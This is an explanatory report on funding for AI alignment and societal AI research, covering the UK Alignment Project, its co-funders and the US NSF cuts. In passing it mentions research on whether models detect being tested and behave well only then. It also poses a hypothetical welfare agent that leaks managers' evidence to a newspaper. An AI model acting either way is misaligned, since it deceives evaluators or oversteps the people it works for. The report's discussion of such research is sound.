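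The institute is flexible about methods and invites applicants from any field. It also welcomes projects on problems that are not on its list if they help to answer one of the two questions. A philosopher is therefore eligible, but her question about whose interests the chatbot should put first is out of scope, because a chatbot that quietly favours the department does not endanger collective security.

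This choice is defensible because almost everyone wants to prevent an AI system from taking over a power grid, so a government can pay for that research without taking sides in a moral dispute. Such failures could also hurt far more people than an unfair chatbot. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who advises the project, says the general goals of alignment "may be simple to state" and that the research lies in making them concrete.

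Making them concrete also leads to disagreement. For example, if the agent in the welfare department found evidence that managers were illegally refusing claims and sent it to a newspaper, a security official could call this a dangerous loss of control, while a claimant might strongly approve. Researchers who want to prevent harmful actions need to know whether this is one of them, but the scope statement does not require them to work that out.

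*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* cites the Alignment Project as an example of government funding for this field, and criticizes alignment research for rarely trying to define values. The project's list of advisers gives this criticism some support. Only two of the seven, Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Marcelo Mattar, mention human values in their statements on the AI Security Institute's site for the project. Most of the others are computer scientists, and the site does not describe any of the seven as a philosopher.

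### What the winners study

The institute described three of the 60 projects to show the range of its portfolio. One is from LawZero, a non-profit founded by Bengio that is building a system called Scientist AI. One component of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The system also tracks where its information came from, to help it separate facts from opinions. Bengio is both an adviser and the founder of a winning organisation, an overlap similar to those at RAi UK. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, so he may have had no part in the decision.

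A second project, at Stanford, tests a training method that could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce. The third is closer to questions about society. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) are applying mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules that lead self-interested people to a chosen result. They want to design institutions and rules for deployed AI systems, and to study how a system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time.

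Part of their project is about what AI systems should remember. A benefits chatbot that remembers past visits saves a disabled claimant from explaining her condition each time, but it also keeps a record that an official could later use against her. The economists could show what the claimant and the department each gain and lose under different rules. But they need a goal before they can use mechanism design to recommend a rule, and a department that wants to help claimants will get a different recommendation from one that wants to catch fraud.

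The winners' own institutions describe three more projects. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous system, and a project called "(Mis)aligned Preferences", on the data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. The second addresses the epistemic side of alignment rather than the normative side. In Germany, the ELLIS Institute has funding for five full-time researchers to spend two years studying whether models can detect that someone is testing them. A model that behaves well only during tests would make every other safety result less reliable.

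None of these six projects is mainly about what AI should value. But they are only a tenth of the total, and the institute and the universities picked them for publicity, so one of the other 54 may be. The institute says the fields it funded include mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science "and more". To pass the first stage, applicants with a normative project would have had to present it as a contribution to security, much as Hawes and Chang presented theirs as a contribution to safer decisions.

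### The larger programme at ARIA

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government, is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme. This is about twice the Alignment Project's total and almost 15 times that of the Systemic Safety Grants. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared Safeguarded AI with the Alignment Project when the latter was still at £15 million. It also estimated that Open Philanthropy, then the largest charitable funder in the field and Transformer's own main funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. By that standard, even the Alignment Project's £15 million was a large addition to the field's funding.

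ARIA's *Funded projects* lists experts in category theory (a branch of abstract mathematics), formal verification and "sociotechnical integration". Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. For a benefits chatbot, engineers might try to prove that it never tells a claimant she is ineligible when the published rules say otherwise. That guarantee would be valuable, but someone has to choose it over others, such as a guarantee that the chatbot never encourages a hopeless claim. The two may be hard to provide together. The sociotechnical teams could study that choice, though the label "sociotechnical integration" is weak evidence that they do.

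ARIA and UKRI also support the Alignment Project, so a total of British AI safety spending that adds their budgets to the institute's could count some of the money twice.

### After the first round

In February and March 2026, the AI Security Institute expected to reopen the Alignment Project that summer. By August, however, its *The Alignment Project* said the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" but expected to offer other academic grants. It did not name a replacement or give a reason.

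On 24 October 2026, the government announced an extra £120 million for the institute. The money is part of a package of about £600 million, which CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* describes as largely for defence against health and security threats. The institute could use some of the £120 million for grants, but it also has to pay for staff and computing, and CNA does not report how the institute will divide the money.

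The same package contains £23 million for research on AI's economic impact, almost six times the size of the whole Systemic Safety programme. This is societal research, though economists are more likely to win the money than philosophers. It could fund studies of which workers lose their jobs, what happens to their wages and which regions suffer most.

### What the institute's own staff study

The institute also studies some of AI's effects on society. Its staff ran large experiments on how conversational AI changes people's minds and published the results in the journal *Science*. Its Human Influence team was hiring an engineering lead in October 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *Current openings*. The institute's research on society therefore continued after the name change, although it seems to concentrate on effects that could threaten security.

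Persuasion also matters for the benefits chatbot. The same technique could encourage a nervous claimant to apply for money she is owed, or talk her out of an appeal she would have won. An experiment can measure how well the technique works in both cases, but a philosopher on the team could help work out when a public service may try to change someone's mind.

Staff research has one advantage over grants, because the institute has early access to new models from the leading companies, which few academics can get. But civil servants choose the research questions, and the institute is part of the department that promotes the use of AI across the economy.

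### Other countries' institutes

Canada's AI Safety Institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) and the Australian institute, which joined in February 2026, all back the Alignment Project. The published list of backers does not show how much any of the three contributed. For a small institute, joining a common fund is cheaper than organising a competition and attracts more applicants, but it also means adopting somebody else's research questions. Canadian and Australian money in this fund pays for technical safety research because the British scope statement covers nothing else.

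The American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has about $10 million a year, an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The Alignment Project's £27 million is worth about $36 million, more than three times the American institute's annual budget. The institute's budget is only part of American spending on the subject. TRAILS alone received $20 million from NSF and NIST. Transformer reports that in July 2025, a week before the British launch, the White House called for funding similar to the Alignment Project's.

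The EU AI Office's contracts for technical safety research are useful when officials know what they need, such as a test for dangerous capabilities. Contracts suit normative questions less well, because officials would have to describe the result before researchers had studied the question.

Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India also have AI safety institutes. None of them is a named backer of the Alignment Project, but that doesn't show what they fund domestically.

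Britain may soon have more influence over the other institutes' priorities. It leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants members to sign an AI agreement, the "Manchester compact", at a summit that November. He has proposed four principles: people should keep control of AI, developers should be open with governments and the public, independent experts should oversee the technology, and "bad actors" should be kept from using it. An institute could justify a great deal of technical safety research under these principles. A study of whom AI systems should serve would fit best under the first, if the institute were willing to ask which people should have control.

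## Grants shared with companies and foundations

OpenAI is paying for about a fifth of the Alignment Project, the British government's £27 million fund for research on keeping AI systems like OpenAI's under control. A private funder's influence depends on both the size of its contribution and the terms, such as whether it sees the applications and whether it signs its own contracts with the researchers.

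Three programmes have published their terms. NSF (2021) set the rules for Fairness in AI, which it ran with Amazon. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) covers a programme that NSF ran with two charitable funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains the Alignment Project's rules in *How to apply* (2025).

| Step | Fairness in AI | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Alignment Project |
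|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the topic | NSF and Amazon | NSF and the two charitable funders | AISI, guided by outside advisers |
| Reviewing applications | NSF alone | NSF, while the charitable funders observe | A panel; each funder may also score |
| Signing the award | NSF and Amazon, separately | NSF | AISI or another funder |
| Receiving reports | NSF and Amazon, separately | NSF, which shares them with the charitable funders | AISI |
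| Rights over results | Free licence for NSF and Amazon | NSF's usual conditions | Terms may differ between funders |

### Amazon and Fairness in AI

NSF announced the first ten Fairness in AI projects in March 2020, according to the CCC Blog. Another 13 followed in 2022, according to Amazon's research website, Amazon Science. Each team applying to the 2021 call could request $600,000 to $1 million for a project of up to three years.

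The programme was more open to normative research than most purely public programmes. NSF acknowledged that different statistical measures of fairness can lead to different conclusions, and that choosing between them "goes beyond the technology domain". It also saw a need for research to bring "normative and other concepts of fairness" into AI.

Suppose a welfare department uses software to pick out claims that may be fraudulent. The department might want the software to be right equally often about the people it flags in each ethnic group, to miss the same share of fraud in each group, and to wrongly flag the same share of honest people in each group. If fraud is more common in one group, no imperfect system can meet all three standards. A computer scientist can prove that the standards conflict, and NSF listed such proofs among the contributions it wanted. Somebody then has to make the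 normative decision about which standard matters most.

However, NSF required the lead researcher to have expertise in computer science, so a philosopher without that expertise could not have led a project on it. Every project also had to do fundamental computing research and test its innovations in real systems. NSF promised that the projects would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems", and a team that concluded the department should not use such software at all would have fit poorly with that aim. Still, the Harvard project on a normative economic approach to fairness won its grant under these rules.

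NSF kept Amazon out of the selection. Amazon could not take part in the reviews, watch them or read the proposals. It learned only how many proposals and organisations had applied, and how many proposals fell into each rating category. After NSF chose the winners, it gave Amazon the lead researchers' names and the budget figures Amazon needed to pay its share. The separation wasn't complete, because academics who also consulted for Amazon could apply if a university was their main employer and they acted only for the university.

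NSF paid its part of each award through a grant, and Amazon paid the rest through a contract or a gift. Amazon could ask for its own reports, phone calls and site visits, and NSF could choose to attend the meetings. Amazon's researchers could also advise a project or take on its students as interns, but only if the academics agreed. The academics were free to ignore the advice.

NSF's terms leave some doubt about whether researchers could share findings with Amazon before publishing them. NSF would not pass on the reports it received, and it told researchers not to give Amazon any non-public information. Elsewhere in the same terms, it told them not to share anything they did not intend to make public. A team that planned to publish an embarrassing finding about Amazon in six months could not tell the company under the first rule, but arguably could under the second.

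Amazon gained most from the rules on ownership. Researchers could patent their inventions, but they had to give both funders a free worldwide licence, which Amazon could extend to other companies. They also had to release their software under a permissive licence such as BSD or Apache, which lets a company use the code in a product and keep its own additions secret. Unless both funders agreed to an exception, NSF ruled out licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. A charity for claimants had the same right to use the software as Amazon, but few charities have the engineers to do so.

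In return, the researchers had to publish all their results promptly, though they could delay publication to file a patent. NSF's terms gave Amazon no veto over publication, but Amazon's separate agreements could have added other conditions.

NSF has since archived the programme. The amounts on NSF's list of awards cover only NSF's share, according to its *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, so adding them up understates what the programme cost. A $1 million project split equally between the two funders would be listed as a $500,000 grant.

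### Open Philanthropy and Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The second programme began in 2023 with a planned budget of $20 million over two rounds. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF towards that budget. NSF awarded the money through its own grants, so researchers did not need a second contract.

The two charitable funders had more access to the selection process than Amazon did. They could observe the reviews and read the proposals, the panels' summaries and the individual reviews without the reviewers' names. NSF made the decisions and barred the funders' employees from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. It gave the funders information from the projects' annual and final reports.

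An observer does not vote, but reviewers may be slower to criticise an idea when they know that the person watching likes it. Letting a charity observe can also help, because it might pay for a good proposal that NSF could not afford. A company that read the same proposal could use the idea in its own products, which is a good reason to keep companies further from the reviews than charities.

The topic closely matched Open Philanthropy's interest in the risks of advanced AI. NSF asked for ways to guarantee that systems that learn from data stay safe in conditions their designers did not foresee. Each team had to define safety for its system and show, mathematically or experimentally, how far the system met that definition. Work that would make a system more accurate but no safer was out of scope.

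In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, about $1 million each. All are technical safety projects. For example, a Princeton team is developing a monitor that can step in when a self-driving car or home robot is about to do something unsafe, and a team at Virginia Tech and Berkeley is working on power systems. Only one project, at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Illinois, mentions aligning AI with human values, and its researchers are developing algorithms to check a system's behaviour rather than studying what those values should be.

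The deadline for the second round was in January 2024, and NSF has archived this programme too. Neither partnership led to a permanent NSF programme on its subject.

### Who can score applications to the Alignment Project

The British rules give private funders more power than either American programme did. After AISI shortlists the applications, an expert panel assesses them, and UK AISI says each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the AI company Anthropic were among the backers when the first round opened. Anthropic was therefore allowed to score a proposal to test whether its own models deceive their users. There is no evidence that it did so, or that any company blocked a project, but NSF's rules would have prevented Anthropic from scoring such a proposal.

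According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company later gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to fund more of the projects that had already passed expert review, and it does not influence the selection. OpenAI is unlikely to have shaped the shortlist, because AISI expected to make its funding decisions in November 2025 and OpenAI announced its grant the following February. It would have more opportunity to influence a later round if AISI kept the same rules.

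UK AISI publishes one safeguard against bias, which is that the final panel must be independent of the staff who help shortlisted teams with their applications. This stops staff from judging applications they helped write, but it doesn't address a funder's commercial interests. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* requires checks on applicants but has no rule about when a funder or adviser must withdraw from a decision. AISI may have an internal rule, and if so, it could easily publish it.

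The AI Security Institute (AISI) says the project's advisers "guide the direction and research focus". One of them, Zico Kolter, is on OpenAI's board, as Transformer noted at the launch, and another, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. People who know how the leading companies build their systems can give better advice, and AISI does not list choosing grants among the advisers' tasks. But Kolter now advises a fund that OpenAI helps to pay for, and a fund's focus can matter as much as its choice of grants.

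Proposals also have to be "actionable". AISI asks applicants to consider how their research fits "industry or regulatory needs", so a proposal could meet this test by helping a regulator rather than a company. A method for making chatbots safer to sell would score well, but an argument that some chatbots should not be sold would need a regulator interested in it.

### Cash and computing credits

According to Greenberg's *UK AI Security Institute Launches New £15M Project*, companies can support the project with grants, cloud computing or venture capital. These forms of support are hard to add up. OpenAI's £5.6 million is a cash grant, which can pay a researcher's salary. AWS offered up to £5 million in computing credits, which the UK government listed separately from the grants. Researchers can spend such credits only on AWS's services, and a pound of credit probably costs AWS less than a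 pound to provide.

The published figures do not show whether the £27 million includes the credits. If it does, the project has about £22 million in other support, and OpenAI's share of that is about a quarter rather than a fifth. OpenAI and AWS together would account for 39% of the £27 million if it includes the credits, or 33% of a £32 million total if it does not. Adding the contributions from Microsoft, which joined at the same time as OpenAI, and Anthropic would raise these percentages, but the AI Security Institute has not said how much either gave.

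### What the extra money buys

The best argument for co-funding is that it pays for more research. At the average grant of £450,000, OpenAI's money would cover about 12 of the 60 projects. These were good proposals that AISI might otherwise have turned down, so the money probably supports research that would not have been funded without it. OpenAI also has no obvious way to keep the benefits for itself, since other companies can use published research.

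Private money can also be more flexible. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends four to six months for projects that AISI funds directly, but six to 24 months for Alignment Project grants in general. Six months is barely enough time to hire someone. If the partners' money allows a team to work for two years, it could make a larger difference than one would expect from the amount.

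Some critics think £27 million is too small to matter. Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, called it "a rounding error" beside the money going into AI development. This is a fair reason to doubt how much the companies are sacrificing, but a weaker reason to doubt the research, because a mathematician or an economist needs a salary and time, and £450,000 pays for a good deal of both.

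A second argument for co-funding is that it gives researchers access to companies' systems, but this argument has less support so far. OpenAI says that companies like itself are best placed to do research that needs its most advanced models, and that outsiders should explore conceptual and theoretical ideas. It offered the project money but did not mention access to unreleased models. The AI Security Institute can give researchers credits for using commercial models through the same interface as paying customers. With these, researchers can test how a model answers a claimant's questions, but they can't find out how the company trained it or whether the next version will be worse. At the launch, City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported some researchers' doubts about voluntary coalitions while companies control access to the most powerful systems.

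The third argument is that results reach products sooner. Fairness in AI was well designed for this because it had permissive licences and required ideas to be tested in real systems. This helps most when a company already wants the result. Amazon could quickly adopt a better way to detect bias in speech recognition, but a permissive licence would not make it act on a finding that it should stop selling a product.

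### Whether company money changes the questions

The main worry about co-funding is that researchers will drift towards the questions companies want answered. Both American programmes required technical work. NSF's hope that AI would win "broadened acceptance" would suit a company, but it is poor evidence of Amazon's influence because governments also want people to adopt AI. UKRI and the European Commission use similar language about trust and uptake in programmes they run without Amazon. Amazon's programme also invited normative research more clearly than NSF's call for AI institutes did.

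Researchers who depend on companies may also hold back their criticism. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla made an early version of this argument in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), which compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They searched public information about computer science professors at four leading North American universities. Among those who worked on AI and whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from a large technology company.

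This is good evidence that the ties were common at universities that train many of the field's researchers. It is weaker evidence about philosophers and sociologists, who work in other departments, and about less famous universities, where companies may spend less. It is also several years old, and companies have since become much richer and more interested in AI. Above all, the figure doesn't measure the ties' effects. A professor who once accepted a small grant from Google counts as funded, whether or not she later criticised Google.

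Even a study that measured researchers' criticism of companies would have trouble showing whether company funding affected it. Suppose a survey of 100 specialists in AI ethics found that 12 of the 60 with company funding (20%) had publicly opposed a company's product, compared with 20 of the 40 without it (50%). The money might not be the reason for the difference. Companies may choose people who already agree with them, and people who dislike a company may refuse to apply. The subject of the research could also explain the difference. Someone who designs statistical tests for bias is more likely than a political philosopher to win a company grant, and has less occasion to say that a product should not exist.

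Amazon took no part in choosing the winners of Fairness in AI grants, so it could not have selected researchers who were already friendly to it. Someone could compare what the winners wrote about Amazon before and after their grants, and do the same for researchers who won similar grants from NSF alone. If only the Fairness in AI winners became less critical, that would be fairly strong evidence that the money had an effect. It would not be conclusive, because the two groups chose different programmes and the study would miss anyone who dropped a critical project before writing any of it.

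Such research depends on good disclosure. Winners in both American programmes had to acknowledge the private funders in their publications, so a reader can see that Amazon supported a paper on fairness. But the example wording that NSF gave them includes no amounts, so a study based on acknowledgements would treat a $50,000 grant from Amazon the same as a $500,000 one. NSF's own list leaves out Amazon's share, so a study based on that list could miss the company's money altogether.

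### Whether the public share shrinks

Private money is welcome when it adds to public money, but it does harm if the government cuts its own contribution in response. Suppose a government plans to spend £15 million on a fund and a company offers another £5 million. If the government still spends the full £15 million, researchers have £20 million. If it cuts its contribution to £10 million, they have the same £15 million, but the company now pays for a third of it and may expect a say in how they spend it.

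UKRI's three-to-one target for private investment rewards officials for finding partners, so it favours subjects that partners like, such as preventing cyberattacks.

The Alignment Project's published figures do not show whether private money has replaced public money. When the UK government announced the £27 million, it gave the size of OpenAI's contribution but not the size of its own. A list of what each backer contributed, with cash and credits shown separately, would let outsiders check.

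## How the United States withdrew funding in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, NSF began ending grants it had already awarded on subjects that the Trump administration opposed. A year later, it began closing its social science directorate, SBE. Research on what AI should value probably lost less money than research on AI's effects on society, mainly because it had received so little from NSF.

### The terminations of 2025

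On 18 April 2025, NSF announced that it would favour research that created "opportunities for all Americans everywhere". Projects that benefited only groups defined by traits such as race or sex no longer fitted its priorities. NSF began sending termination notices the same day, according to Higher Ed Dive's *16 states sue National Science Foundation over wide-reaching research cuts*. The notices went to projects that encouraged women, minorities and disabled people to enter science, and to studies of misinformation and environmental justice.

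The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting effort led by Elon Musk, had recently visited NSF and told its staff to end grants and stop making new ones. FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, reported this soon afterwards in *NSF Terminates Grants and Dismantles Advisory Committees*. NSF's grants office also sent proposals that needed only a final signature back to programme officers for another review. FABBS understood that this review had led NSF to end more than 406 grants, about 90 of them from SBE. NSF also dissolved SBE's advisory committee, through which outside scientists might have objected.

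The first few hundred grants that NSF terminated were worth more than $230 million. By 28 May it had terminated 1,753 grants worth nearly $1.4 billion, as Wattles (2025) reported in *This will ‘devastate scientific research’*. A week earlier, NSF's list had included 800 grants from its education directorate and nearly 300 from its social, behavioral and economic sciences directorate, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025). Nearly 200 grants were on the list because NSF was ending Harvard University's awards as a group.

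SBE therefore accounted for about 18% of the terminated grants, although it awards less than 3% of NSF's budget. This comparison exaggerates the difference because one figure counts grants and the other counts dollars, and SBE's grants tend to be smaller, since social scientists rarely need expensive equipment. But the terminations clearly affected SBE more than most of NSF.

None of these counts lists AI research separately. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder lost a grant for a project on AI literacy, which means helping people understand what AI systems do and where they go wrong. An official could easily confuse such a project with research on misinformation. A lesson on chatbots has to explain that they sometimes invent facts, and a lesson on image generators might show how to recognise a fake photograph of a politician. A search for the word "misinformation" could find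 both lessons, although neither stops anyone from speaking.

Researchers in other fields suspected that they had lost their grants because of a word. Portland State University lost almost $1 million for "Diverse Internships in Semiconductor Careers" one year into a three-year project. Its co-leader, Andrea Goforth, said that "diverse" described the internships and that the recruitment flyers did not target any group. At George Mason University, a laboratory had to lay off three researchers it had hired to study how to interest students in quantum technology, a subject the administration says it wants to promote. *Researchers Scramble Following NSF Grant Cuts* (Zhang, 2025) also reports that NSF refused to consider appeals. The researchers were therefore left guessing at NSF's reasons and could not make the agency check whether it had misread their work.

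NSF let some researchers keep their funding if they changed the wording of their proposals. These researchers told FABBS that NSF sometimes objected to passages that the previous administration had encouraged them to include.

### The legal power to end a grant

NSF's standard reason for ending the awards was that they "no longer effectuate the program goals or agency priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation*. NSF did not accuse the researchers of wrongdoing. The phrase comes from federal grant regulations, which let an agency end an award on this ground if the law and the terms of the award allow it. The new priorities followed President Trump's executive orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. The lawsuits are therefore mostly about whether an agency may change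 its priorities during a grant, and for what reasons.

Sixteen states sued NSF in May 2025, arguing that Congress had required it by law to increase the participation of under-represented groups in science, so it could not decide that such work no longer mattered. A physics teachers' group and other organizations sued in Washington, D.C., partly under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires federal agencies to have good reasons for their decisions. The court in Washington refused to order NSF to restore the grants while the case continued. In March 2026 it allowed claims about some 1,600 grants, worth more than $1 billion, to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *National Science Foundation Fails to Escape Suit From Academics* (2026). By then many researchers had been without their grants for almost a year.

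Researchers at the University of California had more success with a free-speech argument. A federal appeals court unanimously found that the government had probably violated the Constitution by ending grants because of the researchers' viewpoints. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal. NSF and the National Endowment for the Humanities must therefore keep funding $59 million of grants for now, according to Mint's *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End ‘DEI’ Grants*. That is small compared with the $1.4 billion of grants that NSF had ended by May 2025.

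The government had argued that when it pays for speech, it may promote the views it favours. This is partly right, since a health agency can fund advice against smoking without funding advice in favour of it. The appeals court replied that declining to fund a programme at all is different from rejecting particular applicants because of their views.

Suppose NSF is funding ten studies of benefits chatbots and cancels the two that look for bias against minorities. Those two teams would have a good free speech claim. If NSF instead cancels all ten and spends the money on computers, the teams would probably need another argument. The ruling could therefore protect a single controversial project better than a whole field.

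Where researchers sue also affects their chances of resuming a project. The Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) explains that, under the appeals court's ruling, free speech claims can go to ordinary federal courts, while researchers without one must use the Court of Federal Claims. That court mostly awards money and seldom orders an agency to resume a project. Another appeals court has lifted an injunction against the same executive orders, and the Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement.

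Researchers who win back a grant in court can lose it again. In April 2026, NSF suspended at least 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, according to a lawyer for the researchers quoted in WTOP News' *Trump administration again suspends UC Berkeley research grants* (2026). One was a $1.4 million grant for museum exhibits on Indigenous knowledge, which a court had already ordered NSF to restore. The university told the team that NSF had concerns about "foreign funding". A project leader said the project had received none, and NSF declined to comment.

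### The humanities endowment

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for research in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. Its Humanities Research Centers on Artificial Intelligence programme funded university centres that study the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI. The programme suited normative research better than most of NSF's programmes, because a philosopher could lead a centre without proposing technical improvements to AI.

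NEH also cancelled grants in 2025. DOGE officials relied on ChatGPT to choose which ones to target, according to a New York Times report cited by Mint. A language model can sort thousands of project summaries quickly, but it may misclassify a book on the history of segregation as a diversity programme. A scholar who loses a grant this way needs to know who made the decision and whether anyone checked it. The AI centres could study such questions, which would also arise if a welfare office used a chatbot to refuse benefits.

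The University of California case covers NEH as well as NSF grants, so the Supreme Court's decision leaves the protection in place for the university's researchers funded by either agency. It does not directly restore grants to researchers elsewhere. For 2027, the White House has proposed further cuts and changes at the humanities agencies, according to George Mason University.

### Closing the social science directorate

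In its *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress*, NSF argued that SBE's research "advances Administration priorities" by making Americans safer and more productive. But the administration still wanted to cut SBE and reduce NSF's whole budget to $3.9 billion.

Congress refused and gave NSF $8.75 billion in January 2026. The report accompanying the law said that no directorate should lose more than 5% of its 2024 budget. *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026), by COSSA, a group that lobbies for social science, called this an important signal that NSF should keep supporting every field. It also noted that instructions in earlier House and Senate reports still applied unless the final report contradicted them. One House instruction encouraged NSF to support research on AI's implications for society, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations CJS FY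 2026 Bill Summary* (2025).

The 5% limit was in the report, not in the law. The law gave NSF about $7.2 billion for research as a single sum. For decades, Congress has let the agency's scientific experts divide that sum between directorates and has used reports to explain what it expects. Agencies usually comply, partly because the same committees write their next budget, but courts do not generally treat a report as binding. This arrangement was meant to keep politicians from choosing between sciences, but it also left NSF's leaders room to drop social science.

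On 3 April 2026, NSF's leaders announced that they would close SBE in the 2027 financial year, which began that October. NSF planned to move SBE's support staff to other parts of the agency, along with any grants that "align with Administration priorities". Later that month, Trump fired all 22 members of the National Science Board, which oversees NSF.

SBE had almost stopped making awards by then. It had made only seven by 28 May, according to figures from the advocacy group Grant Witness that Riddle cites in *The potential consequences of cutting funds for behavioral science*. It normally makes hundreds a year. COSSA's *SBE Messaging Guide* (2026) mentions a rumour that NSF planned to give SBE 1% of its 2026 budget. That would be about $88 million, compared with the roughly $247 million SBE usually awards in grants.

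In August, NSF announced $1.5 billion of new funding opportunities, with none for SBE. A spokesperson said that SBE "has not been shut down" and described the changes as "prudent planning". But *Future remains uncertain for U.S. federal funding of behavioral, cognitive science* (McMurray, 2026) cites a former director who said NSF had frozen hiring and was not replacing programme directors when their terms ended. Even with new money, SBE would have few people left to write a call or choose reviewers. A psychologist at Northeastern University had already closed most of his laboratory and laid off his technician because he had nothing to apply for.

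Three scientific societies and two researchers sued NSF on 9 November. They argue that the agency broke the Administrative Procedure Act by giving no official explanation, and that it cannot carry out its legal duty to support basic social science without SBE. According to Higher Ed Dive, SBE provides nearly two-thirds of federal grants in these fields, and the complaint lists the "use and effects of artificial intelligence" first among the subjects of projects that it says will never happen. Common Dreams' *Scientists Sue as Trump Administration Tries to Deliver 'Crushing Blow'* reports that the plaintiffs also say NSF's leaders had to consult the National Science Board and did not.

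NSF may reply that it has not yet made a final decision that a court can review. Its lawyer used that argument in May in a dispute over a supercomputer for climate research, according to Eos' *UCAR Sues Federal Agencies*. The August statement that SBE remains open would support the same argument here. The researchers can answer that NSF has already gone beyond a proposal by stopping SBE's competitions and reassigning nearly all its permanent staff.

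### Cancelled, unspent and proposed

News reports often put all these losses together, but they differ in law and in how easily Congress or a court could reverse them.

| Kind of loss | Amount | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants NSF cancelled by 28 May 2025 | 1,753 grants worth nearly $1.4 billion | Courts have restored some |
| Money SBE would normally have awarded in 2026 | Seven awards by 28 May; the usual total is about $247 million a year | Congress provided money for NSF's research, and researchers are suing over SBE's closure |
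| Cuts proposed for 2027 | NSF from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion, with nothing for SBE | Congress has not agreed |

Adding these amounts together would be misleading. The $1.4 billion appears to be the value of whole grants, and researchers had already spent some of it. For example, if Portland State spent its grant at an even rate, it had spent about a third before NSF ended the project.

In the second case, NSF may still give computer scientists the money it would once have given sociologists, so social science can lose a great deal of funding while taxpayers save nothing. If NSF left the money unspent, the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 could apply, because it limits the president's power to withhold money that Congress has approved.

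The proposed cuts have no legal force unless Congress adopts them, and Congress rejected very similar ones the year before. The House bill for 2027 would give NSF $7 billion, 20% less than in 2026, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). Neither the bill nor its report mentions the plan to eliminate SBE, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF*. In mid-November, the Senate committee proposed about $8.8 billion. In its report, the committee rejects the elimination of SBE and criticises the administration for ignoring the earlier limit on cuts, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

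Negotiators were still working on a final version in late November, with temporary funding due to expire on 11 December. If they follow the House, NSF could treat the silence about SBE as permission to close it. The Senate's wording would be better for social scientists, but as before it is in a report, and the earlier report language did little to constrain NSF.

### The administration's reasons

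White House spokesperson Kush Desai said in May 2026 that innovation comes from "hard sciences", not "ideologically-driven" social sciences. An earlier report from Senator Ted Cruz described many SBE-funded programmes as "neo-Marxist class warfare propaganda". To justify ending misinformation research, the administration argued that efforts to fight misinformation could violate Americans' right to free speech.

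The free speech argument is a good reason to be careful about funding tools that help people remove posts. Software that finds false posts about vaccines can also find posts that embarrass a minister, and officials are sometimes wrong about what is false. The argument is a much weaker reason to end a study of why people believe false posts, or a project that teaches people to check a chatbot's answers.

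In *FY27 Science Budget*, Finkelstein, who did her doctoral research in social psychology, defends the administration. She argues that Trump is not killing the field, and presents the dispute as one over how to restructure federal science. The White House believes earlier governments spread research money across too many goals, and wants to concentrate it on emerging technologies (such as AI), energy, national security, health and space.

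An elected government is entitled to set priorities like these, and politics also influenced grants before 2025, when researchers added passages on diversity to please the previous administration. These are reasons to change the next call for proposals, but they do not justify ending a three-year project after one year, when a university has already hired people to work on it.

The researchers reply that work on AI itself requires social science. Aron Culotta, a computer scientist at Tulane University, told Riddle that the ways AI can go wrong are "almost all at that human-AI intersection point", mentioning deepfakes and people who grow attached to chatbots. The American Economic Association's *The Future of NSF Support for Economic Research* (2026) makes a similar case and credits NSF with decades of research on technological change. The plaintiffs in the SBE lawsuit add that the administration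 has never explained why whole subjects such as psychology and economics would be ideological.

These are strong arguments for societal research, but they do less for normative research, which SBE rarely funded even before 2025.

### What the administration funds instead

The administration still wants to fund AI research. The National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) would cut the agency's budget by more than half, but it lists AI as one of two "Frontier Initiatives", along with quantum information science. Congress has also backed AI, including $30 million in its 2026 agreement for a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing power.

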